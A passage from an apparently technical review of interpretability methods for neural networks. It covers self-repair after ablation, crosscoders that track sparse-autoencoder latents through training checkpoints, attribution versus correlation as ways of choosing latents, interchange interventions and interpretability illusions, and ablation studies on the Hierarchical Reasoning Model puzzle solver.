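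At middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Compensation was quite predictable at layer 23, where the layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the later layers' response. If compensation also restored 70 percent of the margin lost by removing the late-stage latent in the margin example, the mean margin would fall by 0.75 instead of 2.5, and accuracy would stay above 99.99 percent.

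Rushing and Nanda looked at single attention heads and ordinary text, using models from several families. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Normalisation alone offset roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, although this percentage is hard to measure precisely.

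They also traced part of the repair to a small number of neurons in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for at least 10 percent of one head's contribution in more than 40 percent of cases. But the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors for more than 16 percent of the tokens where repair was strongest.

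Self-repair is less of a problem when the goal is only to identify the important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually still stand out when self-repair hides part of their effect. Self-repair is a bigger problem for comparisons between stages, because these depend on the size of the effect. If a latent's effect falls by half during training, a modest increase in self-repair could explain the whole drop.

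Both studies ablated attention layers or heads, not SAE latents. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether individual features have a Hydra effect. Removing one latent is usually a smaller change than removing a layer, so later components may respond differently.

### Compensation that develops during training

There is some evidence that networks learn to compensate at a particular point in training. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the activation. In five of seven families of open language models, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one added. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, while the contributions of layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

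In OLMo 7B, a model with public checkpoints, this pattern was absent after 5 percent of training. It appeared in the middle layers by 21 percent, then grew stronger and spread to more layers. Checkpoints from two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, showed the same progression.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by changing the size of the earlier layer's contribution in trained models. When they doubled that contribution, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added part of the missing contribution, especially early in the network.

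They also approximated the next layer by a linear function and looked at how it treats different directions. If a change $\Delta$ lies along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the next layer adds about $\lambda\Delta$, so the total change is

$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1+\lambda)\Delta$$

Where layers corrected each other, many of the strongest directions had a $\lambda$ near −1, which means the next layer almost entirely reverses a change along that direction. Others had a $\lambda$ near 0.5, which means the next layer amplifies the change by half. Suppose a latent's direction has $\lambda = 0$ early in training and $\lambda = -0.7$ later. Removing one unit of the same latent would then change the next layer's output activation by one unit early in training but by only 0.3 units later, because the next layer would have learned to correct most of the change.

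Nobody has shown that this happens to SAE latents. Patrawala and colleagues tracked the cosine similarities through training, but they didn't repeat the ablations at each checkpoint. They also note that removing a whole contribution puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the network's response may be unrelated to its ordinary corrections. Still, their results give reason to doubt that later layers respond to an ablation in the same way at every stage.

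### A latent that the output layer can't read yet

A latent can also have little effect because later parts of the network haven't learned to use it. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix, the readout, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If a latent's direction reaches the output unchanged, and we ignore normalisation, it adds

$$h_j\, d_j \cdot (w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})$$

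to the margin, where $w_{\text{right}}$ and $w_{\text{wrong}}$ are the rows for the two answers. Suppose the latent has strength 2 throughout training. If the difference between the rows has a component of 0.05 along the latent's direction early on, the latent adds 0.1 to the margin. If that component later grows to 1, the latent adds 2. Its effect increases twentyfold while its strength and direction stay the same.

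*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind in Pythia-1B. After 1,000 training steps, the model continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". With the readout from the end of training applied to the same final activation, "are" scored higher than "is". The activation already contained enough information to choose the right verb, but the model's own readout did not yet use it correctly.

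The readout changed most between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through Pythia's training. In small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate, the gap between what the activations contained and what the model answered closed sooner when the rate was higher, with little effect on the final loss. Each small model was trained only once, so the exact timing may vary between runs.

If removing a latent matters more at a later stage, the reason may therefore be that the readout has learned to use it. This learning increases the latent's influence on the answer without changing what the latent represents.

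### Following the same latent through training

To make any of these comparisons, we must be able to identify the same latent at two checkpoints. An SAE trained on one checkpoint may not fit another, because the directions that represent features can rotate during training. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and points 60 degrees away from the latent's direction. An encoder that projects onto the latent's direction gives the feature a strength of $\cos 60° = 0.5$. Subtracting the latent then removes only $\cos^2 60° = 0.25$ of the feature, so the ablation would have a weak effect at that checkpoint even if the network relied entirely on the feature. If the SAE sets strengths below 0.6 to zero, the latent stays inactive and the ablation does nothing.

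Training a separate SAE at each checkpoint doesn't solve this, because separately trained SAEs learn different dictionaries even from the same network. The latents that together reconstruct the dominant direction rarely recur in a second SAE. In Delisle and Tan's ten models, they made up about 1 percent of all active latents, but their share of the total ablation damage was 2 to 66 times their share of latents. The most important latents in two separately trained SAEs could therefore differ almost completely even if the network hadn't changed.

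Bayazit and colleagues avoided both problems by training crosscoders on several checkpoints at once. For each input, the crosscoder reads the activation from every checkpoint and computes a single set of latent strengths. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with a separate set of directions:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_c W_e^c x_c + b_e\Bigr), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_d^c f + b_d^c$$

Here $x_c$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$. Latent 100 is therefore the same latent at every checkpoint, but its direction can rotate, grow or shrink.

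They studied subject–verb agreement, in which the model must prefer "have" to "has" after "The octopi", for example. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million training tokens to over 90 percent after 4 billion, and then stayed about the same up to 286 billion. For each latent and checkpoint they estimated the indirect effect, which is how much the margin between the right and wrong verb falls when one sets the latent to zero. (They measured the margin in log-probabilities, which gives the same difference as logits.) They then computed how each latent's effect was divided among the checkpoints:

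$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

The table shows four of the latents they describe, out of a dictionary of 16,384.

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "man", alone or within a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
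| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, many of the most important latents responded to particular words or endings, while later ones more often responded to grammatical classes. The changes continued after accuracy had levelled off, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed them. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, several early latents responded to a grammatical pattern in one language, while later ones more often covered several languages.

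Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders to follow features across checkpoints. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. The researchers also linked the features' development to the model's performance on tasks.

Bayazit and colleagues used gradients to estimate the indirect effects, since ablating every latent separately would take too long. To check the estimates, they ablated the ten most important latents for each task one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. The ratio of damage between checkpoints had an average rank correlation with RelIE of 0.945 in Pythia-1B and 0.952 in OLMo-1B. A measure based only on the length of the latent's direction at each checkpoint, which reflects how strongly the latent appears in the activations, had lower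 correlations with that ratio, at 0.787 and 0.843.

This shows that the estimates agree well with real zero-ablations, but zero-ablations have the weaknesses described above. RelIE also removes some useful information. In the margin example, the latent contributes 0.5 early and 2.5 late, which gives RelIE values of 0.17 and 0.83. It would look like a late-stage latent, although it supplied the entire margin early and only half of it later. Because the formula uses absolute values, a latent that helps by 0.3 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.3 at the next gets 0.5 for both, so RelIE would not show that its effect reversed.

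Bayazit and colleagues also set effects below 0.1 to zero, which can exaggerate differences between checkpoints. A latent with effects of 0.09 and 0.11 would get RelIE values of 0 and 1, as if only the later checkpoint used it, when its shares without the cutoff are 0.45 and 0.55. Some latents that appear specific to one checkpoint could have effects just above the cutoff at that checkpoint and just below it at another.

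The crosscoder can also obscure a change between checkpoints. It computes a latent's strength from all the checkpoints together, so the later model's activations can help determine when a latent counts as active in the earlier one. If two checkpoints have different features that respond to the same inputs, the crosscoder may represent both with one latent. A shared latent is therefore good evidence that two features occur together, but weaker evidence that they have the same function.

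However, some of the results are hard to explain by a general growth in margins. The latent for plural nouns had less than half as much effect after 286 billion tokens as after 4 billion, while the latent for prepositions gained almost all of its effect over the same period. If every contribution had grown in proportion, neither latent would have lost influence. Self-repair could still explain the loss, but Bayazit and colleagues did not measure self-repair.

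### Evidence for a real change of role

The pattern for plural nouns and prepositions suggests what better evidence would look like. Suppose a network has a mean margin of 5 on the same inputs at two checkpoints. A crosscoder identifies latents A and B at both checkpoints, and researchers compare each ablation with that checkpoint's unablated reconstruction.

| Latent removed | Fall in margin at the first checkpoint | Fall in margin at the second checkpoint |
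|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Matched control | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The network's overall confidence can't explain this reversal, because the mean margin is the same. If the network had become more fragile in general, the control would also have shown a larger effect. If mean and resample ablation gave similar results, the reversal would also be unlikely to come from an unusual response to setting the latent to zero.

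The network might still use A at the second checkpoint but compensate when A is removed, which is called self-repair. Researchers could test for this by removing A while holding the outputs of all later layers at their original values. If the margin then fell by 2.5, A would still be contributing as before, and later layers would have learned to compensate for its removal. This test only works if A contributes directly to the output. If A acts through later layers, freezing them also blocks its normal effect, so it would be better to remove A together with its suspected replacements.

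If A really had lost its effect, the next step would be to find out whether A or the part of the network that reads it had changed. For direct contributions, the method of He et al. can distinguish the two by combining activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. If A's activations from the second checkpoint still raised the margin under the first checkpoint's readout, the change would be in the readout rather than in A.

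Even then, a fall in the margin doesn't show which step of the computation the latent serves. In the marker task, a latent could help the network find the marked numbers early in training and help it add them later. Removing it would produce wrong answers at both stages, perhaps with the same fall in margin. To detect the change in the latent's role, researchers would have to look at the intermediate steps. Removing the latent early in training should make attention miss some of the marked numbers, while removing it later should leave attention able to find them all but make the network add them incorrectly.

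## Which tests distinguish a mechanism from a correlate?

Researchers usually choose which latents to ablate as Xu did, by ranking them on how closely their activity follows the task or behaviour. But the experiment on deceptive answers showed that the latents best matching a concept may not be the ones that change the output.

### Choosing latents by correlation or by effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines how well ranking latents by a statistical importance score predicts the effects of intervening on them. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked of the 39 latents selected by the score barely changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much. The researchers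 picked this example afterwards to illustrate the mismatch, but they also give a general reason why it can happen.

Suppose every activation we observe has the form $(x, 0)$, and the model's output score is $x$. A second model with the score $x - 10y$ would give the same outputs on all these activations, so no statistic computed from them could tell the two models apart. Subtracting a latent with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and strength 1 lowers the score by 0.6 in the first model and raises it by 7.4 in the second. A latent can have a nonzero $y$ component even though the activations have none, because other latents cancel it in the reconstruction.

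Proposition 1 in the paper generalises this. If an intervention moves activations, on average, in a direction that is not a combination of the differences between observed activations, the observed data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proposition does not apply if the observed activations vary in every direction. In the experiments, however, each group of comparable prompts contained at most eleven prompts, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the group's activations differed.

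With access to the network, researchers can compute its response instead of inferring it from examples. Let $H$ be the activation, $F(H)$ the output score and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives the rate at which the score changes in each direction, so the average effect of a small intervention is approximately

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

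Guo and colleagues call this the attribution. For a zero-ablation at one token position, it is $\Delta(H) = -h_j d_j$, where $h_j$ is the latent's strength and $d_j$ is how much the score rises per unit along the latent's direction. If $h_j$ is 2 and $d_j$ is 0.3, the attribution on that input is −0.6.

One study compared a latent's attribution with the prediction of a linear probe fitted to the latent's activity, and traced the gap to three sources, including curvature and correlation. Curvature matters because the slope of a line fitted across many prompts can differ from the model's average local slope. Correlation matters because a latent's activity often rises and falls with something else that affects the output. For example, if two entries of the activation are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first predicts a full effect, but changing the first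 doesn't change the output.

The remaining source of the discrepancy is that a latent may be active on exactly the inputs where the score is sensitive to it. Suppose a latent has strength 10 on one input in ten and is inactive on the rest. The score has a slope of 1 along the latent's direction where the latent is active, and a slope of zero elsewhere. Ablating the latent lowers the score by 10 on the active inputs, or by 1 on average. Multiplying the average strength, 1, by the average slope, 0.1, predicts a fall of only 0.1.

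The experiments used GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public SAE, on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple addition. When ablating a single latent had any effect, gradients predicted the sign of that effect correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and probes in 17 to 35 percent. The probes did worse than a coin flip partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. They often predicted zero because they read only the last token, where many of the latents were never active. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of these zeros but still overstated the effects.

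Sets of latents selected by attribution also had larger effects on new prompts than sets selected by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, in every combination of model and task. They had larger effects than sets selected by the importance score from the Turkish example in three of the four models.

However, gradients describe the effects of small changes. When the researchers raised latents to five times their maximum observed strength, the predictions were off by more than half for most latents. A large effect also doesn't show what a latent does. Guo and colleagues leave open whether a latent is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, so attribution is better suited to finding candidates, which then need further tests.

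### Necessity against a matched control

Ablation can rule out a latent that merely accompanies a behaviour. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) gives an example from indirect object identification, a standard test for GPT-2. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 answered 239 of 300 such prompts correctly. The latent most strongly associated with its failures was labelled "cryptographic keys" and had an average strength of 10.3 on failures and 0.2 on successes.

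The latent responded to the phrase "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that contained it. If the latent caused these failures, ablating it should have increased the number of correct answers, but the number fell from three to two. This is good evidence that the latent was not the sole cause. A group of latents could still be responsible, because nine others were almost as strongly associated with failure and the researchers ablated only one.

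When an ablation lowers accuracy, the result needs a matched control, preferably a set of latents whose removal changes the activation by the same amount. Otherwise the selected latents may look important only because removing them changes the activation more. Guo and colleagues checked for this by dividing each effect by the size of the change in the activation, and the sets chosen by attribution kept their advantage over those chosen by correlation.

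Even an effect well above the control doesn't show which step of the computation the latents contribute to. Self-repair can also hide the effect of latents that the network uses.

### Sufficiency when only the chosen latents remain

The sufficiency ratio defined earlier gives latents credit for lucky guesses. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a score that corrects for this:

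$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures performance, $N$ is the whole network, $C$ is the part that remains, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything replaced. In the marker task, a set unrelated to the answer would therefore score zero instead of 0.125.

A score above 1 is possible but not desirable. The benchmark applies this formula to circuits, which are sets of model components and the connections between them, and measures performance by the margin. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 3.2 across circuit sizes for one method on indirect object identification in Gemma-2-2B. The circuits preferred the right name far more strongly than the full model did, probably because they left out components that reduce that preference. They therefore describe the model's behaviour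 poorly, so the benchmark has a second measure that penalises any distance from 1.

Even a score of exactly 1 doesn't show whether the latents hold the marked numbers or their sum.

### Swapping values between inputs

An interchange intervention copies the latents' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and tests whether the answer changes as predicted. Take two sequences from the marker task with markers in the same places. The first has the values 5, 6 and 3, so its answer is 6. The second has 1, 4 and 2, so its answer is 7. We run the network on the first sequence but set the chosen latents to their activations from the second.

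| What the latents hold | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Number of markers | 6 |
| First marked number | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10, so 2 |
| Sum of the first two | 5 + 3 = 8, so 0 |
| Sum of all three | 7 |

Ablation could make the network fail in all four cases, whereas the swap gives a different answer in each. However, latents that hold the three numbers separately would also give 7, just like latents that hold only the sum. We can distinguish the two with a third sequence, with the values 5, 0 and 2, whose answer is also 7. The latents should have the same strengths on the second and third sequences if they hold only the sum, and different strengths if they hold the separate numbers.

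Mueller and colleagues apply the same test to language models. A model that adds digit by digit has to carry a one for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47. Copying the carry value from the second problem to the first should therefore change the first answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

The table compares several ways of dividing up an activation, with scores for Llama-3.1-8B at the best layer for each method. For SAE latents and for neurons (here, the individual entries of the activation), a trained mask selects which ones to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains the directions themselves, so that swapping along them has the predicted effect.

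| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the right choice | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Position of the right choice | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Carried one | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

The first row is an easy test because the activation contains little else that matters when the model is about to answer, so replacing the whole activation works too. The second row is a more informative test because it requires separating the position from the letter. Swapping the position should make the model answer with the letter at that position in the original question. SAE latents did worse than neurons on this test, and slightly worse than replacing the whole activation.

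DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions on the task, while the SAEs were public ones trained on general text. But SAE latents also generally did no better than neurons, which are not trained for the task either, apart from the mask. On these tasks, rewriting the activation as latents did not make the variables easier to isolate.

The low interchange scores for the carried one in addition are hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may store it in a form these methods can't capture. A low score can therefore mean that the dictionary is poor or that the researcher's account of the task is wrong. The circular representations of numbers found in Llama make a wrong account plausible, since a model that adds using circles need not carry digits.

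In a later competition, two variants of DAS with nonlinear steps raised the best score for a city's continent in Llama from 83 to 89. The score for the carry stayed at 65 with the simpler variant, and the other variant had no result for it. Arad and colleagues, who describe the competition, caution that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't contain, and call for more controls.

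### Interventions that create their own effect

Even ordinary straight directions can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The output ignores $h_1$, $h_2$ is zero for every input, and $h_3$ passes the input's value to the output. If we start with the input 1 and copy in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 5, as if we had swapped $h_3$. This happens because the intervention transfers the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs to $h_2$, which normally never varies.

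Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and found a similar case in GPT-2. In indirect object identification, GPT-2 represents whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this information among the hidden units of one MLP. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the swap reduced the preference by only 13.5 percent. Swapping all the hidden units made the preference slightly stronger.

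By contrast, swapping along a direction in the activation after the same layer reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, so the model now preferred the wrong name on average. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of this direction that the relevant attention heads don't read, the reduction was still 127.5 percent. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction there with a strong effect.

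In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a large ignored part. To show this, they apply the check to $h_3$ in the tiny network. Removing the ignored part leaves only 20 percent of the effect, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

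This counterexample depends on the length of the vector. Removing the ignored part shortens it from 1 to 0.45, and the 20 percent comes from using the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues rescaled such vectors to length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling makes the loss larger, but here it restores the whole effect, making the hidden units $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output 5. The rescaled check also fails to catch the illusory direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction, and removing the ignored part of either vector leaves that direction. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the check is reliable in larger ones.

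Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, and they regard this as a failed search rather than a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently shifts the margin by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. They point out that such a direction may only reproduce the answer it was trained to produce, and they recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

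Both groups agree that the intervention changes the output but disagree about whether it reveals something about the model. Our question depends on whether the signal passes through the direction when nobody intervenes. The result for the whole MLP suggests that it doesn't, and Wu and colleagues' own measurements fit this, with scores of about 4 percent in the MLP and 70 percent in the activation after the layer. SAE latents can mislead in the same way, because swapping a latent's value moves the activation along a fixed direction that may combine parts the model uses with parts it doesn't. It therefore helps to swap the whole activation as well, and to test latents at a point the signal has to pass through.

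### Comparison with a supervised dictionary

One can also build directions without searching for those with the largest effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for indirect object identification, where earlier work had established which information GPT-2 uses. They described each prompt by the repeated name, the other name and the order of the two. The direction for a given value is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the overall average:

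$$u_{\text{name}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{name}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

In one test, researchers tried to change "John" to "Mary" inside the model by subtracting a supervised direction for John and adding one for Mary. They then checked whether the model predicted the same next token as when they inserted the activation from a prompt that really contained "Mary". If this edit works with the supervised directions but not with an SAE's latents, the information is available in a simple form and the SAE has failed to isolate it.

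The SAE directions could differ from the supervised ones, but each edit could change only two latents, typically by removing one and adding another. The researchers also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed. This matters because a large enough dictionary could have a separate latent for every combination of names and order. Swapping one such latent for another would produce the right answer by replacing all three attributes at once, without separating them.

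Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but TopK autoencoders came close to it, especially when the researchers could choose the best latents for each edit regardless of their labels. An SAE with its decoder directions frozen at random starting values did much worse, so training had found useful directions.

These results came from SAEs trained on sentences from the task itself, and the TopK autoencoders had three active latents to match the three attributes. Standard SAEs trained on general text did even worse. An SAE can therefore separate the variables of a known task under favourable conditions, but this is weaker evidence that it can do so when nobody knows the variables or how many there are.

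For the marker task, a supervised dictionary would need only the average activation for each of the eight sums. If swapping these averages at a layer changed the answer as predicted, the result would give a clear standard for judging Xu's SAE at that layer. If the swaps failed at every layer, the network might not store the sum in this form, and the problem might not be the SAE.

### Specificity to the task

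A latent may pass the earlier tests and still affect many other things. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using artificial sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The latents looked well separated when judged by correlation. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents.

The researchers then selected a latent for each concept by its attribution, set it to five times its maximum strength, and used probes at the last layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on unrelated ones. With almost uncorrelated training data, the average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.33. The earlier specificity scale also includes the intended effect in the denominator, so a ratio of 0.25 corresponds to 0.2 on that scale.

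The sum covers seven to nine unrelated values, such as "past tense" or "positive sentiment", so at a ratio of 0.25 a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended effect. Such strong steering could also cause side effects that a smaller change would not. Still, the ratios contrast sharply with the correlations. A few latents had much better ratios than average, near or above 1.

Steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Two latents that both change sentiment can also have effects that add up, so this result doesn't show that the latents control separate things. A specificity test therefore has to measure the effects of steering on other tasks directly. If steering has no side effects on those tasks, it could still affect tasks the test didn't include.

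### Stability across dictionaries

SAEs trained on the same activations can differ, so the last check is to train new ones with other seeds and dictionary sizes, then repeat both the selection and the interventions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated their analysis with five seeds, which changed the prompts but not the SAE. The "cryptographic keys" latent ranked first for only one seed, so the ranking was unstable even with the SAE fixed. Training new SAEs could add further variation.

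Comparing the effects of groups of latents is a better test than requiring every SAE to learn the same latents. If two SAEs split the same circular representation into different latents, swapping either group should still change the model's answer in the same way. Recurrence across seeds is weak evidence that a latent is part of the mechanism, because a latent for a common, strong signal can appear with every seed even if the network never uses that signal.

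## What have causal tests found in puzzle solvers and language models?

Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a network that solves puzzles in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. Removing the 50 most active latents of an SAE did about as much damage as removing 50 random ones. They concluded that the network distributes its computation, which is much like Xu's conclusion. In language models, other researchers have found small sets of latents whose removal destroys an ability, while removing matched controls leaves it mostly intact.

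### A puzzle solver with two states

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a network with 27 million weights that solves Sudokus, mazes and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 without writing out any steps. For each cell of the puzzle it holds two activations, a low-level state $z_L$ and a high-level state $z_H$, and it updates them in turn:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\ z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\ z_L)$$

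Here $x$ represents the puzzle, and $f_L$ and $f_H$ are small transformers. Each inference step has four low-level and two high-level updates. After up to 16 steps, the network reads its answer from $z_H$.

Without intervention, the network fills in 81.8 percent of Sudoku cells correctly. Setting $z_H$ to zero lowers accuracy by 6.8 percentage points at the first step, 13.0 at the thirteenth and 26.0 at the last. Setting $z_L$ to zero at a single step lowers it by at most 1 point.

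Zeroing $z_H$ lowers the score more at later steps, which suggests that $z_H$ becomes more important, but an early ablation also leaves the network more time to recover. Two other results suggest that it does recover. Zeroing $z_H$ at all 16 steps lowers the score by 19.3 points, less than zeroing it at the last step alone. Zeroing $z_L$ at all steps also lowers the score by 19.3 points, although zeroing it at any single step has little effect.

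Swapping states between puzzles gives clearer evidence. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the high-level state $z_H$ at the fifth step with the one from another Sudoku, accuracy fell from 78.3 to 17.7 percent and the output shifted towards the other puzzle's constraints. The same swap of $z_L$ lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. The network can largely rebuild $z_H$ when it is missing but doesn't correct it when it is wrong, so $z_H$ must hold information about the particular puzzle.

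In mazes, the low-level state $z_L$ matters more than zero-ablation suggests. Zeroing it at any single step lowers the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 percentage points, but replacing it with the state from another maze lowers the share by 43 to 56 points from the fifth step onwards.

Rodrigues and Kang describe the process as gradual refinement. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found instead that the answer to a given Sudoku typically becomes correct suddenly, in a single step. Both can be true, because an average over many puzzles rises smoothly when the puzzles jump at different steps.

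### Probes and their base rates

At the last step, linear probes on the two states detected whether a digit broke the row, column or box rule with 87 to 88 percent accuracy, and whether a maze answer contained a valid path with 92 to 96 percent accuracy. Removing a probe's direction hardly changed the network's answers, and its effect was similar to that of removing a random direction.

Some of these accuracies are about what a probe would get by always giving the most common answer. The network's paths are valid in 92.4 percent of mazes, so always answering "valid" would do about as well as the probe on $z_L$. The probes for whether a Sudoku cell is correct scored 82.5 and 83.3 percent, and about 82 percent of cells are correct. The probe for which digit a cell holds is more convincing, because it reached 98.9 percent accuracy on $z_H$ with ten possible answers.

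Removing one direction may also leave much of the information available to the network. Probes trained with different seeds for the same Sudoku variable had an average cosine similarity of about 0.71, so removing one probe's direction removes only about half ($0.71^2$) of the squared length of another's.

### Fifty latents against fifty others

For the SAE test, Rodrigues and Kang encoded the state, set the chosen latents to zero, decoded the result and let the network continue. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the untouched network, in percentage points. Accuracy is measured by correct cells for Sudoku and ARC-AGI-2 and by valid paths for mazes.

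| Network and task | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, Sudoku | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Released model, mazes | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| Fine-tuned model, ARC-AGI-2 | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| Retrained with the standard method, Sudoku | −1.59 | −1.37 |
| Retrained with full backpropagation, Sudoku | −29.64 | −29.63 |

The last two rows show a test of whether the training method explains the result. HRM's standard training computes gradients only for the final update of each state. Rodrigues and Kang suspected this might prevent localised features from forming, so they trained a second network with gradients through all the updates within a step. The damage was much greater in this network, but the top latents still caused no more damage than random ones.

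This procedure discards the reconstruction error and uses the untouched network as the baseline, so every drop includes the drop caused by the reconstruction itself, $R$. $R$ cancels when we compare two sets, so the experiment shows that the top 50 latents matter about as much as the random 50, but not how much either set matters. On Sudoku, $R$ could be zero, in which case each set would account for a drop of about 3.5 points, which would fit a distributed computation. But $R$ could also be about 3.4, in which case neither set would matter much and the drops would mostly measure how badly the SAE fits.

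Running the network on the reconstruction with no latents removed would settle this, but neither the main results nor the appendices on SAE training and the retrained networks include such a run. In language models, reconstructions do increase loss, and *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* attributes part of the increase to error that is not a linear function of the activation.

Several details favour the second reading. Of the 2,048 latents in the dictionary, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1 percent of the time. If the random sets came from the whole dictionary, about 44 of the 50 latents in a typical set were almost always zero already, and only about four were active more than a tenth of the time. Zeroing those few would have to do as much damage as zeroing the 50 most active latents together.

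The drops also don't grow steadily with the number of latents removed. On Sudoku, the drop was 12.12 points after removing the top 32 latents, but only 3.63 after removing the top 50. Removing random sets of the same sizes produced similar drops of 12.37 and 3.42 points. (The 3.42 is from the appendix; the main text gives a slightly different figure.) Something other than the choice of latents must have changed between these runs.

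The strongest hint comes from the network with full backpropagation. The test covered 200 puzzles, or 16,200 cells, so the 0.01-point difference between the two ablations is about two cells, while each ablation spoiled about 4,800. The two ablations also had similar effects on individual puzzles. A paired test gave a p-value of 0.93. With such a small average difference, this implies that the puzzle-by-puzzle differences had a standard deviation of at most about 3.5 points, or three cells. Ablating two unrelated sets of latents is unlikely to spoil an average of 24 cells per puzzle and produce such similar results unless something common to both runs did the damage. The reconstruction is an obvious candidate. Another possibility is that both ablations push the network to a floor below which its accuracy can't fall much further. The match wouldn't be evidence for distributed computation in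 either case.

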